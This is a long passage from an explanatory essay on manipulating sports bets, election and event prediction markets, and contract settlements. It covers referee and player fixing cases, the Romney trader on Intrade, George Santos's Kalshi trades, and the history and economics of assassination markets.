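A referee can do more to fix a football match than most players, because a single penalty or red card may decide it. In 2005, a Berlin court convicted the German referee Robert Hoyzer for his part in a match-fixing scheme. He had received about €67,000 and a television from the gambler Ante Sapina. In one cup match, Hoyzer awarded two penalties against Hamburg, a first-division club, and sent off one of its players. Hamburg lost 4–2 to Paderborn, a third-tier club.

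Sapina also went to prison, but later returned to fixing on a much larger scale. In November 2009, prosecutors in Bochum, Germany, said they suspected a network of manipulating about 200 matches in nine countries. The network bribed players as well as referees and worked mainly in minor leagues and little-watched matches, where salaries were low.

Sapina did not always need a particular team to win. He admitted paying a Bosnian referee €40,000 to ensure that a World Cup qualifier between Liechtenstein and Finland in September 2009 had at least two goals in the second half. The match ended 1–1, with both goals after half-time. A referee can produce such a result by awarding penalties to either side, without favouring one team.

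German betting shops would not take stakes large enough to cover bribes of this size. The network therefore bet with Asian bookmakers, partly through a London broker who could place large sums without revealing who was behind them. These bookmakers accepted large bets on obscure European matches and were hard for German investigators to supervise.

In May 2011, the Bochum court sentenced Sapina and another organiser, Marijo Cvrtak, to five and a half years each for fraud. Germany had no specific offence of match-fixing until 2017. The courts reasoned that anyone who places a bet implicitly assures the bookmaker that he has not rigged the event, so a fixer deceives the bookmaker each time he bets. Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld this reasoning but sent part of the case back because of how the lower court had calculated the losses. Sapina received five years after a retrial in 2014.

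### Fixing one player's statistics

Bookmakers also take proposition bets, or bets on a detail of a contest. In basketball, many of these concern one player's points or rebounds (a rebound is a catch after a missed shot). A player can lower his own totals without help by leaving the game.

Three cases from the National Basketball Association (NBA) involve such bets. Jontay Porter, a reserve for the Toronto Raptors, has admitted his part. Terry Rozier, then with the Charlotte Hornets, denies the charges against him, which the Associated Press set out in *Terry Rozier wants to play in the NBA again* (2026). Malik Beasley, then with the Milwaukee Bucks, at first denied the charges against him but has since agreed to plead guilty to at least one charge, which neither side has named, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former Laker Malik Beasley agrees to plead guilty in federal court* (2026).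 Detroit Sports Nation's *Former Piston Malik Beasley Reaches Deal With Federal Prosecutors* gives the betting totals in his case.

| | Porter (admitted) | Rozier (alleged) | Beasley (alleged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Left two games early in 2024 | Left a game early in March 2023 | Aimed above or below his expected figures in at least four games in 2024 |
| Reward | Relief from gambling debts | $70,000 | Bribes, and relief from debts |
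| Bets | One was $80,000 to win $1.1 million | More than $250,000 | More than $75,000, for a net gain of at least $121,000 |
| Position in early December 2026 | Pleaded guilty in July 2024 | Trial set for February 2027 | Plea hearing set for 9 December 2026 |

Porter played about four minutes in the first of the two games before complaining of an eye injury. In the second, he played less than three and said he felt ill. The $80,000 bet on the second game was a parlay, a combined bet that pays only if every part wins. Parlays are cheap because several unlikely things usually have to happen together. Four even-money bets, for example, would combine into a contract that costs about $0.06 and pays $1. But a player who leaves after three minutes falls short on all his statistics at once. The bookmaker found the bet suspicious and froze it, so the bettor did not collect the $1.1 million. The NBA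 banned Porter for life in April 2024.

Rozier's case is close to the line between outcome manipulation and insider trading. Prosecutors say he told a friend he would leave the game early, citing a leg injury the team had not reported, and that the friend shared or sold the information. Rozier manipulated the outcome if he left because of the bets, but if he would have left anyway, the bettors only had inside information. The U.S. Department of Justice initially charged a scheme to use inside information, and Rozier now faces bribery charges as well. Basket USA's *Terry Rozier ne sera pas jugé avant 2027* gives the alleged payment as $100,000 rather than $70,000.

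Players can also fix a statistic upwards, as Malik Beasley allegedly did. In *Former NBA star Malik Beasley pleads not guilty to gambling charges* (2026), the Associated Press describes a game against the Los Angeles Clippers in which the bookmakers' line for his rebounds was 3.5. With a second left and his team seven points ahead, Beasley ran past four players to take his fourth rebound, which a spectator would see as unusual effort. One bettor made $3,252, while others misunderstood the plan, bet on a low total and lost.

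Debt gave the gamblers leverage over both Porter and Beasley. Beasley had lost millions of dollars gambling, and prosecutors say that he owed money to Ed Davis, a former teammate who helped to run the scheme. Davis has pleaded not guilty. A high salary is weak protection if the player has already spent it. A lender can also pay him by cancelling his debt, which costs the lender little if he didn't expect repayment.

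### No-balls at Lord's

A single play is even easier to arrange. In August 2010, an undercover reporter for the *News of the World*, a British newspaper, paid £150,000 to Mazhar Majeed, an agent for several Pakistani cricketers. Majeed told him which three deliveries would be no-balls in a Test match against England at Lord's, a ground in London. A no-ball is an illegal delivery, usually because the bowler has stepped over a line, and it gives the batting side one run. Mohammad Amir bowled two of the three no-balls and Mohammad Asif bowled the other, as Majeed had said they would.

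Three runs rarely affect the result of a match in which the teams score hundreds. Bowlers also overstep by accident, so the no-balls would probably have passed as mistakes without the reporter's recording. The newspaper did not bet on the no-balls, which Majeed had offered mainly to prove that he controlled the players and could supply more valuable fixes later.

Amir and Majeed pleaded guilty. In November 2011, a London jury convicted Asif and the team's captain, Salman Butt. The four sentences ranged from six months for Amir to two years and eight months for Majeed.

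Majeed's barrister told the court that Asif had received £65,000, Butt £10,000 and Amir £2,500. He said Asif received the most because Majeed wanted to keep him from joining a rival fixer. If so, competition between fixers had raised the price of a no-ball well above the minimum the bowler would have accepted to deliver one.

### The pitch-rigging case against Clase and Ortiz

American bookmakers let people bet on individual pitches in baseball, such as whether the next will be a ball (a pitch outside the strike zone that the batter does not swing at). In November 2025, prosecutors in New York charged Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz, two pitchers for the Cleveland Guardians, with conspiring to rig such bets. Both pleaded not guilty.

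The trial, which began in November 2026, concerned 18 pitches by Clase between 2023 and 2025 and two by Ortiz in June 2025. Prosecutors say that bettors won at least $460,000. Complex's *Judge Keeps Wire Fraud Charge Alive Against Guardians Pitchers* gives the alleged sums for Ortiz's two pitches:

| | 15 June 2025 | 27 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Staked on a ball | $13,000 | $18,000 |
| Returned to bettors | $26,000 | $37,000 |
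| Promised to Ortiz | $5,000 | $7,000 |
| Promised to Clase | $5,000 | Not reported |

On the first pitch, the bettors gained $13,000 and owed the two players $10,000, which left them $3,000. If they had staked less than $10,000, they would have lost money after paying the players. Baseball has since capped bets on single pitches. The two payouts total $63,000, about half of which was the bettors' returned stakes. Prosecutors put the winnings on Ortiz's pitches at no less than $60,000, which seems to include those stakes. The bettors' profit on his pitches may have been about $32,000 before bribes.

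Such small bribes are hard to explain given what the players stood to lose. Ortiz earned $782,600 in 2025. If he expected being caught to cost him only one season's pay, a $5,000 bribe would have been worth taking only if he thought the chance of being caught was below about 0.6%. Clase had a five-year contract worth $20 million. In KSL's *Fate of Cleveland Guardians pitchers Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz*, a prosecutor says that both men were short of money and that Clase's bank account had fallen to $4,500. Friendship may also have been a motive. Prosecutors say that Clase passed tips through a lifelong friend who had moved in with him, according to Diario Libre's *Fiscalía acusa a los lanzadores Clase y Ortiz de amañar lanzamientos* (2026).

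The prosecutors' account also shows that a fix can fail even when one player controls the act. In May 2025, Clase allegedly threw a pitch outside the strike zone on purpose, but the batter swung and missed, so it counted as a strike. The Los Angeles Times' *Two Cleveland Guardians pitchers charged with betting on pitches* (2025) reports that a bettor then sent Clase an image of a man hanging himself, and that Clase replied with an image of a sad puppy. The Source's *Federal Judge Rules Guardians Pitchers Luis Ortiz, Emmanuel Clase Will Face Pitch-Rigging* (2026) recounts three other occasions when Clase allegedly planned a fix but his manager never sent him into the game.

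A single pitch is weak evidence of intent. The betting odds on Ortiz's pitches implied that about half would be balls anyway, so one miss can at most double the odds that he meant to miss. Ten misses in a row could multiply those odds by about a thousand, but only if investigators chose the ten pitches without knowing how they turned out. Betting records meet that condition because bettors must pick the pitch in advance. An unusual run of winning bets may still show only that somebody was lucky or knew a pitcher's habits, so prosecutors also look for messages and payments.

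In their messages, Clase and his contacts wrote about "chickens" and "roosters", which prosecutors say were code for pitches. His lawyers say he was discussing cockfighting, which is legal in the Dominican Republic, where he was born. Prosecutors also argue that some pitches were too wild to be accidental. Before the trial, Ortiz's lawyers told the judge that one of his best defences might be to accept the strength of the case against Clase and argue that Clase had used him without his knowledge. The judge still refused to try the two men separately.

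*Jury in betting trial of Guardians' pitchers Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026, the second day of deliberations, the foreperson told the judge that the jurors were at an impasse. The judge told them to return on 7 December, and they had not reached a verdict when the article appeared.

### What prosecutions can and cannot show

These cases indicate that a fix is most likely to fail when fixers place bets or communicate with the people involved. Fixers have to place large bets on events that normally attract small ones, and bookmakers sometimes refuse or freeze those bets, as they did with Smith and with Porter's associates. Fixers also have to tell players what to do and bettors what to expect, which leaves messages and witnesses. The prosecutors of Clase and Ortiz relied partly on testimony from several men they said had taken part.

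The recorded prices of fixes are also useful, though they come only from schemes that were caught. In the American cases, the promised payments range from $5,000 for fixing a pitch to tens of thousands of dollars for fixing a game.

The number of prosecutions is a poor measure of how common fixing is, partly because the cases are connected. Shane Hennen, a professional gambler from Las Vegas, pleaded guilty in both the Philadelphia case and the New York case that involves Rozier, according to Field Level Media's *Vegas bettor pleads guilty to game-fixing, point-shaving schemes*. Prosecutors charged another gambler, Marves Fairley, in both cases. Once investigators have a gambler's phone and bank records, they can trace many of his fixes, so a single lead may produce several prosecutions. If investigators had missed Hennen and Fairley, the public record might show far fewer fixed games, even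 though just as many had taken place.

A rise in prosecutions does not prove that fixing has become more common. Legal betting has spread to 39 American states since a Supreme Court ruling in 2018. This gives fixers more places to bet, but licensed bookmakers also keep records and report suspicious customers, which makes fixes easier to find than when most of the money went to illegal bookmakers.

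## Bettors who moved election and event markets

Bribing enough voters to fix a national election would cost far more than bribing four basketball players. Bettors who wanted to influence elections have more often tried to move the betting odds, hoping that a candidate who looked like a winner would attract votes and donations. If that works, manipulating the price is a way to manipulate the outcome. Many newer contracts depend on one person's decision, such as whether a politician will attend a speech, and these can be as easy to fix as a single baseball pitch.

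### Election betting in New York before 1944

Before scientific polls existed, New York newspapers printed Wall Street's betting odds almost every day in the weeks before an election. *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) estimates that people bet $158 million, in 2000 dollars, on the 1916 presidential race, more than twice what the campaigns spent. Party officials bet openly, and Tammany Hall, the Democratic organisation in New York City, reputedly kept a betting fund.

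In 1916, Democrats complained that people were sending betting money to Wall Street to lengthen the odds against Woodrow Wilson. They said farmers in upstate New York feared that his opponent, Charles Hughes, would win and that others would learn they had voted for Wilson. Hughes was the slight favourite in the betting but lost the election.

Rhode and Strumpf searched newspapers for accusations of manipulation and found 46. Nineteen alleged that bettors had deliberately pushed the odds away from a fair price. The other 27 concerned wash bets, which confederates make with each other for show, and bluffs, in which someone offers a bet and withdraws it when another person accepts. They then compared the odds in the week before each accusation with those in the five days after it.

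The wash bets and bluffs had little or no effect. When newspapers accused Republicans of manipulating a presidential market, the Democrat's price fell by about 2 cents on the dollar and recovered the next day. When they accused Democrats, the Democrat's price rose by about 12 cents over two days and then dropped back sharply. When Rhode and Strumpf also included races for governor and mayor, the effect of Democratic manipulation seemed to last longer, with the price still above its earlier range five days later.

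These results are weaker evidence than the experiments where researchers placed the bets themselves, because nobody knows what the odds would have been without the alleged manipulation. Real news about a candidate could have moved the price, and a losing bettor could then have blamed the other party. Presidential races also produced only 11 accusations of full manipulation. But the odds were generally accurate, which suggests that manipulation did not distort them much for long. Most accusations involved attempts to make a favourite look stronger, yet favourites won more often than their odds implied.

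A distortion that lasted only a weekend could still have influenced voters, because half of the alleged manipulations took place within about four days of the vote.

### Raids on Bush and a wall of orders for Romney

Electronic exchanges record the exact time of each trade, which makes short distortions visible. In 2004, the price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election fell sharply twice on TradeSports, an exchange in Dublin. On 13 September, it fell by 13 points in 14 minutes, and Rhode and Strumpf could still detect the effect about 45 minutes later. On 15 October, it fell from 54 to 10 in three minutes, but they could no longer detect the effect statistically three minutes after the selling stopped.

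TradeSports attributed the October collapse to one investor. Anyone who sold at those prices and immediately bought back would have lost more than 10% of the money. However, the trades involved only about $20,000 and received wide press coverage, including in *The Wall Street Journal*. If the investor wanted publicity, the trades were cheaper than a full-page advertisement in the *Journal*, which cost about $200,000.

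A much larger distortion appeared in 2012 on Intrade, the successor to TradeSports. In *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Rothschild and Sethi (2015) examined every trade in its presidential market, using records that gave account numbers instead of names. One trader bet steadily on Mitt Romney and against Barack Obama, and lost almost $6.9 million. He accounted for about a quarter of all the money bet on Romney over the market's two years, and a third of the money bet on Romney in the last two weeks.

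Trading records show that on the afternoon of the election, this trader had offers on Intrade to buy more than 40,000 Romney contracts at 28 to 30 and to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70 to 71. Nobody could push Obama's price above that level without first buying everything he had for sale. At 7.30 p.m., this would have taken more than $100,000, and other traders could not transfer new money to Intrade quickly enough.

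Obama's price on Intrade therefore stayed near 70 for hours while it rose on Betfair, a British exchange. The trader spent more than $375,000 between 7.30 and 9 p.m. He withdrew his orders just as voting ended in Colorado, the last swing state to close its polls. Intrade's price soon rose to match Betfair's.

Rothschild and Sethi consider three explanations. The trader may have believed in Romney's chances, but then he should have preferred Betfair, where the same bet was consistently cheaper, though they concede that an American would have found Betfair harder to use. He may have been hedging a bet against the stock market, which would have lost money if a Romney victory had lifted share prices. But share prices rose slightly as Obama's victory became clear, so the hedge would not have worked. They think it more plausible that he wanted to make Romney look competitive, to help donations,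 morale and turnout. The timing of his withdrawal fits that explanation but does not prove it.

Most of the trader's $6.9 million loss came from betting on the losing candidate rather than from distorting the price. In the last months of the race, contracts on Obama were 5 to 10 points cheaper on Intrade than on Betfair. If the trader overpaid by that much on each of his roughly two million contracts, which would have paid $10 each if he had won, the distortion cost him between $1 million and $2 million.

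Betfair's price is the best available, though imperfect, estimate of what Intrade's price would have been without the trader. The gap between the two prices may have had other causes, since 87% of Intrade's traders only bet on one side and many may have been wishful thinkers. Betfair's price also can't show whether anyone voted differently. Rothschild and Sethi doubt that the trader achieved any wider goal, because people noticed the strange orders that afternoon and posted pictures of them online.

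In an experiment with more than 23,000 Dutch voters, a party gained support when researchers presented its poll results as rising. The party's level in the polls made no significant difference. If voters respond to betting prices in the same way, a trader who only holds a price steady gives them little reason to change their minds.

### Berlin in 1999 and Polymarket in 2024

A party can ask its supporters to buy its contracts. Before Berlin's 1999 state election, supporters of the Free Democrats, a small liberal party, received an email urging them to do so on a market whose prices a local newspaper published. The price implied that the party would win about 4.2% of the vote, less than the 5% it needed to enter the state parliament, and voters may desert a party they expect to fall short. The economists Jan Hansen, Carsten Schmidt and Martin Strobel later studied the case.

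The Free Democrats won only 2.2%. Their price had been almost twice as high as it should have been, but it had reached that level before the emailed appeal went out, so the appeal can't have caused the whole error. Party members may have been buying before then, though.

In October 2024, a French trader known as Théo used several Polymarket accounts to bet about $30 million on Donald Trump winning the US presidential election. Trump's price rose above 60 cents while most statistical forecasts put the race close to even. Critics suspected that Théo was trying to create momentum for Trump. Polymarket said it had found no evidence of manipulation. Théo told *The Wall Street Journal* that he only wanted to make money, and that he had paid for private polls asking people how they expected their neighbours to vote.

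The way he traded supports his account. He said he split his bets into small orders to avoid moving the price, whereas the Romney trader placed large orders that everyone could see. The fact that his bets won is weak evidence about his motive, because a manipulator's bets on Trump would also have won. Trump's victory is also weak evidence that the price was right, since an event with an even chance happens half the time.

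### George Santos and the State of the Union

George Santos, a former Republican congressman convicted of fraud, was better placed to move a price because the contract was about his own behaviour. In February 2026, Kalshi let people bet on whether he would attend President Trump's State of the Union address. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates event contracts, found that Santos had first bet that he would attend and then that he would not. The law firm Akin summarises the CFTC's order in *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading in State of the Union* (2026), which Mondaq republished.

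| February 2026 | What Santos did | What happened to the price |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 22 February | Bought "yes" contracts | Not reported |
| Early on 22 February | Asked on the social network X which suit he should wear to the address | "Yes" rose sharply within hours, and he sold all his contracts at a profit |
| 23 February | Posted that his trip had become "a nightmare" and that bad weather might cancel the address | "Yes" fell substantially |
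| Hours later | Posted a video insisting that he would attend, and began buying "no" contracts about 40 minutes afterwards | "Yes" rose after the video |
| 24 February, the day of the address | Posted that "watching SOTU from an airport tv was not part of the plan" | "No" rose significantly, and he sold those contracts at a profit |

Santos settled the case on 31 July 2026. He agreed to give up his profit of $17,569.98 (NOTUS, *George Santos Settles Kalshi Insider Trading Case With the CFTC*) and pay a $17,500 penalty. He also accepted a three-year ban from trading on exchanges the CFTC oversees. According to The Block's *Former Rep. George Santos agrees to pay $35,000 in CFTC settlement*, he neither admitted nor denied the findings. Hours later, he vowed on social media to shut Kalshi down, Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *Fortune*.

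This was the CFTC's first manipulation case in a prediction market. The CFTC described the contract as one "whose underlying event" Santos "controlled" (Foley & Lardner, 2026). But the conduct described in the order was mainly price manipulation. Santos sold both positions before the contract settled, so he profited from the price changes that followed his posts. Akin mentions an undisclosed flight cancellation, which may explain why Santos missed the address. The account of the order does not suggest that he stayed away to win.

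Santos's control over the outcome still mattered because it made his statements believable. Traders who recognise that a rumour is false can normally bet against it with some confidence, but those who doubted Santos's video had to consider that he might find another flight.

That control explains the CFTC's choice of charge. The agency's earlier cases over event contracts had alleged insider trading, which requires misusing information that belongs to someone else, and Santos's travel plans were his own. An assistant who learned of the cancelled flight and bet on it before the public knew could have faced an insider-trading charge.

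Kalshi later imposed its own sanctions on George Santos, a permanent ban and a $71,356 penalty, according to the Washington Examiner's *Kalshi bans George Santos for life*. If Kalshi can collect that sum on top of the CFTC's penalty, such a scheme would break even at about a one-in-six chance of being caught, down from about one in two.

### Candidates and a chief executive

Other politicians had bet on themselves before Santos. Akin reports that on 25 February 2026, the day after the address, Kalshi fined a candidate for governor of California $2,246.36 for trading a contract on his own candidacy. It fined a candidate in Virginia's Democratic primary for the US Senate $6,229.30 for the same offence, and suspended both for five years. Kalshi did not have to show that either had tried to change the result, because its rules bar anyone with any influence over an event from betting on it.

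A candidate who bets on herself to win has one more reason to campaign. Betting on herself to lose is more harmful, because she could win the bet by withdrawing. If contracts on her victory cost $0.60, she could buy contracts on her defeat at about $0.40 and earn about $0.60 on each. A candidate with a 2% chance of winning would earn only about $0.02 per contract. The candidates who could profit most are therefore those with the most to lose by quitting. A minor candidate may find it more useful to buy contracts on her own victory as cheap publicity, which is price manipulation rather than outcome manipulation.

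Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, changed the result of several contracts for fun. Kalshi and Polymarket had let people bet on which words Coinbase's managers would use on their earnings call in October 2025. At the end of the call, Armstrong said he had been following the market, then read out "Bitcoin", "Ethereum", "blockchain", "staking" and "Web3". Everyone who had bet against those words lost.

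No public evidence suggests that Armstrong had bet, and the sums would hardly have tempted him. Traders had staked about $84,000 across the two exchanges, while Coinbase was worth tens of billions of dollars. But reading out five words took no effort, and an employee who drafts the chief executive's remarks might find winnings of a few thousand dollars worth having. Akin points out that far more people can influence event contracts than a company's share price.

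### Outsiders who try to change the record

Most bettors have no such control over the event they bet on. Some may find it easier to change the record used to settle the contract, which is called settlement manipulation.

In March 2026, Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of *The Times of Israel*, reported that an Iranian missile had struck open ground near the town of Beit Shemesh. Polymarket had a contract on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and its rules excluded intercepted missiles. Fabian said that strangers pressed him to write that the object was debris from an interception, and that some threatened to kill him when he refused. The missile had already landed, but changing his report might have been enough to change who got paid.

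The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, publishes a map of the fighting in Ukraine that Polymarket uses to settle bets on which towns Russia has captured. In November 2025, the institute said that someone had made an unauthorised edit to the map that falsely showed a Russian advance in the town of Myrnohrad. The edit appeared shortly before a contract on the town settled, and the institute later removed it. The institute's statement did not establish that anyone had made the edit to win a bet.

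Weather contracts often depend on one thermometer. In April 2026, the French weather service, Météo-France, filed a complaint about suspected tampering with its equipment at Charles de Gaulle airport, near Paris. Recorded temperatures had jumped by several degrees on two evenings, and some Polymarket bettors had won money on results that had looked unlikely. The complaint does not prove tampering, but warming a thermometer can be much easier than warming the air over a city. Readings from nearby stations would show whether the rise was real.

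Contracts on the most-streamed song have a similar weakness, because people can pay for automated plays. If the streaming service later deletes plays it considers fraudulent, the result of the bet depends on whether the contract settles before or after the deletion.

### Gannon Van Dyke and the raid on Maduro

The case of Gannon Van Dyke, a former master sergeant in the US Army's special forces, is harder to classify. Prosecutors say he bet on the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, while helping to plan it. According to Infobae's *La defensa del exmilitar acusado de apostar con información sobre la detención* (2026), they allege that he joined the planning around 8 December 2025 and also took part in the operation. Between 27 December and 2 January, he allegedly placed 13 bets on Polymarket totaling about $33,034. US forces captured Maduro on 3 January, and Van Dyke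 allegedly made a profit of $409,881. He has pleaded not guilty.

If all his contracts had paid out, these figures would imply an average price of about 7.5 cents. Prosecutors say he moved most of the money through a foreign cryptocurrency wallet and later asked Polymarket to close his account, claiming he had lost access to his email.

All the charges concern what he knew and what he did with the proceeds. *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (The Legal 500, 2026) lists two counts based on rules against trading on government information and a third that alleges insider trading in breach of a duty. The remaining counts are wire fraud and money laundering. At a hearing in October, Judge Margaret Garnett described the core of the alleged crime as "using confidential or classified information as part of your role as a government official" (Fisher, 2026,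 *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*).

Van Dyke is not charged with causing the raid or changing its course, and one sergeant could not have ordered it. But a planner may influence the timing of an operation, and some of his contracts would have become worthless if nothing had happened by 31 January. If he had argued for an earlier date because of his bets, he would have been manipulating the outcome. To prove that, prosecutors would have to show what he would have advised without the bets. They don't need to show this for the information charges, because misusing the information to trade is an offence whether or not the raid goes ahead.

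His bets at least gave him the same aim as his commanders. A soldier who bet that the raid would fail would have had a reason to sabotage it. Even bets on success can endanger an operation, since a sudden rise in the price could warn the target.

Van Dyke's lawyers argue that the contracts were gambling, not swaps, the type of financial contract that the commodities law covers. On 26 October, Garnett refused to dismiss the case but left that question for trial. The CFTC has also sued Van Dyke, and that case is on hold until the criminal one ends.

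Prosecutors predicted in a filing of 1 December that the soldier would also claim such betting was common among military personnel, according to The Straits Times' *Soldier claims military bets on secrets is common, US says*. Garnett said that other people's conduct was irrelevant unless the soldier could at least show that he knew about it and had heard that it was legal. In early December, his lawyers were also disputing whether prosecutors could try him in New York. Jury selection and the trial were due to start on 7 December 2026.

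## Assassination markets, proposed and built

A bet that a leader will lose power usually pays if someone kills him. This is an unwelcome side effect on most exchanges, but it is the purpose of an assassination market. People pay into a pool, and the money goes to whoever correctly predicts the date on which a named person will die. Someone who plans to kill the target is best placed to predict that date.

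Suppose 250,000 people each put $1 into a pool for whoever correctly predicts the day a 50-year-old official will die. The official can expect to live for roughly another 10,000 days, so a stranger who picks a day at random has about one chance in 10,000 of being right, and the guess is worth about $25. Someone who could kill the official on the chosen day would win $250,000.

A fixer in an ordinary bet can win only what other traders will stake against her. Donors to an assassination pool, however, expect to lose their money and want the event to happen, so the prize can be large even when trading is thin.

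Paying for a prediction also obscures the purpose of the payment. Donors can say they rewarded a forecast, and the winner never has to admit causing the death. The winner might even be innocent, like a doctor who knew the target was seriously ill and bet on that knowledge.

### From Timothy May to Jim Bell

The idea developed among the cypherpunks, subscribers to a mailing list founded in 1992, many of whom hoped that encryption would weaken governments. Timothy May, a former Intel physicist who helped start the list, had predicted in a 1988 manifesto that anonymous trading would make markets for assassinations possible. He called such markets "abhorrent" but did not think they would stop the technology from spreading. He discussed them again in *The Cyphernomicon*, a long FAQ he released in 1994.

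Jim Bell, an American libertarian, proposed paying for killings by offering prizes for correctly predicting deaths. In *Assassination Politics*, an essay he had been posting in parts since 1995, Bell (1997) imagined an organisation that would list officials who had violated people's rights and collect anonymous donations towards the prize for each name. His examples included the federal agents responsible for the deadly sieges at Ruby Ridge and Waco. He predicted that hardly anyone above the level of county commissioner would risk staying in office. He also thought wars would end, because he believed leaders start them only when other people will die in their place.

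He based his moral argument on the libertarian principle that nobody may use force first. In a message to the list, Bell (1996) argued that taxation is force, that everyone who works for the government shares in the proceeds, and that killing such people is therefore self-defence. He compared the state to a mugger who robs the same man every day, and said the victim need not wait for the next robbery. He saw no limit to the force a taxpayer could use, since the government would go on collecting taxes even if someone killed ten of its agents.

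Other cypherpunks objected, including some who shared Bell's dislike of government. Simon Spero, to whom Bell was replying, had written that the scheme allowed unrestricted violence and that no libertarian could defend it. Anonymous (1996), writing to the list earlier that year, thought the idea was possibly the worst nonsense ever to appear there.

Bell answered Spero that he would list only people who had already used force or fraud. But he conceded that he could not stop a rival organiser from listing anyone else, and compared this risk to the misuse of guns where owning them is legal. The concession badly weakens his argument, because self-defence requires an attacker and a market of this kind pays out on any name that attracts enough money. A gang could raise a pool against a judge or a witness.

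Bell also claimed that probably only the killer would have broken the law. That is doubtful, because courts consider what people intended their payments to achieve, and he had explained the intention at length. He later went to prison twice in cases that did not involve a killing, first for obstructing tax officials and using false Social Security numbers, and then for stalking federal agents.

### The Policy Analysis Market

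Many Americans first heard of assassination markets in July 2003, because of a Pentagon project with a different purpose. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, was funding the Policy Analysis Market to forecast events in the Middle East. Reason (2003), an American magazine, quoted the project's plan to trade contracts on the economic, civil and military future of Egypt, Jordan, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Turkey. Other contracts would cover the effects of American involvement in each country. The Pentagon hoped to enrol 10,000 traders by October and expected to spend $8 million setting up the market.

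Typical subjects would have been Syria's economic output or political instability in Iran. Science News reported that the developers also invited people to suggest topics on the project's website, and speculated that these might include terrorist attacks and assassinations. Sample screens in the background of the site showed contracts on the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, the overthrow of the king of Jordan and a North Korean missile attack.

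Two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, denounced the project at a press conference on 28 July. Wyden called it "a federal betting parlor on atrocities". The Pentagon cancelled it the next day, and John Poindexter, who ran the DARPA office responsible, left within weeks.

Robin Hanson, who had helped to design the market, replied that the senators had described it wrongly. He later wrote that the violent examples filled less than 2% of two sample screens, and that a colleague had added them as colourful illustrations of miscellaneous contracts. He was right about what the market was mainly meant to trade, though the senators had not invented the examples. The planned contracts were much harder to exploit than a bet on one man's death. A bomber could do little to change a country's annual output, although a single large attack might shift a measure of its political instability.

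Hanson then considered the project that the senators had thought they were attacking. *Terrorism Futures*, a post by Peter (2005) on the Bayesian Investor Blog, described the result as a defence of the straw man. Hanson argued that people have scraps of useful information about which targets and methods terrorists will choose, and that a market might get them to reveal it. In Peter's summary, such a market would be worth far less than markets that forecast how changes in security spending would affect the harm from terrorism. It would also need a way to avoid paying the attackers, the problem that Shi and colleagues' payment rules address.

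Net Exchange, a company that had worked on the original market, soon announced a private version that it said would leave out contracts on violent events.

### The sites that opened

In 2013, an anonymous programmer opened a website called Assassination Market, which collected bitcoin donations. The targets included President Obama, US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, and Swedish justice minister Beatrice Ask. That November, the largest pool, on Bernanke, held about 124 bitcoins, worth roughly $75,000 at the time.

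By 2015, observers suspected that the operator had abandoned the site. By the start of 2018, the rise in bitcoin's price had increased the nominal prize for killing Bernanke more than tenfold without new donations, making its 124 bitcoins worth more than $1 million. Someone cashed out the site's bitcoins that year. In November 2026, Obama, Bernanke and Ask were all still alive.

Augur, a trading platform where anyone could create a contract, opened in July 2018. Within weeks, users had listed bets on whether several famous people would die before the end of the year, including Donald Trump, the businessmen Jeff Bezos and Warren Buffett, the actress Betty White and Senator John McCain. These were two-sided bets rather than donated pools, so anyone hoping to profit from a death needed others to bet against it.

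About a month after the launch, Augur as a whole had only a few dozen users a day, and the death contracts attracted very little money. The foundation that developed the software said it had no power to remove the contracts. The people who voted on settlements could declare an unethical contract invalid, in which case it would pay the same amount on every outcome. McCain died of brain cancer that August, and the other four were still alive when their contracts expired.

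No publicly known killing has been tied to the 2013 site, to Augur or to any other assassination market.

### Small pools and doubtful payment

The prizes were small compared with the risk. Suppose a potential killer would give up $1 million to avoid prison. With a prize of $75,000, he would come out ahead only if his chance of capture was below 7.5%, and people who attack a guarded official are seldom that likely to escape. The calculation is different for someone who already wants to kill the target, because the prize only has to add to his existing motive.

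A winner would also have trouble collecting, because an anonymous organiser can keep the money. Besa Mafia, a fraudulent website that offered killings for hire, seems to have done this to its customers. One of them, Stephen Allwine, paid the site thousands of dollars in bitcoin to have his wife killed. When no killer came, he murdered her himself in 2016.

If other people can see the bets, they can copy them. If a pool divides a $75,000 prize equally among everyone who names the right day, and nine people copy the killer's confident prediction, his share falls to $7,500. Bell wanted predictions to stay secret until after the death, which would prevent copying but leave the killer dependent on an organiser he can't identify.

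These obstacles may explain why nobody is known to have killed for such a prize, but the record is too small to tell. The two sites were little used and had only a handful of protected or well-known targets, so they would probably have led to no killings even if such pools seriously tempted a few people. They provide almost no evidence of what would happen with a $50 million pool that everyone trusted to pay out.

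### The Dortmund bus bombing

An attack in Germany shows that at least one person was willing to risk killing people for a market profit. On 11 April 2017, three bombs exploded beside the team bus of the football club Borussia Dortmund as it left a hotel for a Champions League match. The blasts injured the player Marc Bartra and a police officer.

The bomber, Sergej Wenergold, had used borrowed money to buy options that would gain value if the club's shares fell. Prosecutors calculated that he could have made about €500,000 if the price had dropped from over €5 to €1. He left letters at the scene to make the attack look like Islamist terrorism. He admitted the bombing but said he had not meant to kill anyone. In November 2018, a court in Dortmund convicted him of attempted murder and sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

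Like Roger Duronio, who sabotaged PaineWebber's computers in 2002, Wenergold controlled his attack but not the share price, which fell only slightly. A contract on a player's death would have removed the uncertainty about the price. In other respects, the stock market suited him better than any assassination market would have, because he could buy many options without raising a pool from donors and could rely on being paid.

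Investigators traced him partly through the market's records of his purchases, some of which he had made over the internet connection at the team's hotel. Exchanges that reliably pay winners usually have their identities on record. The anonymous sites offered killers better concealment but no assurance of payment.

### Leaders and wars on public exchanges

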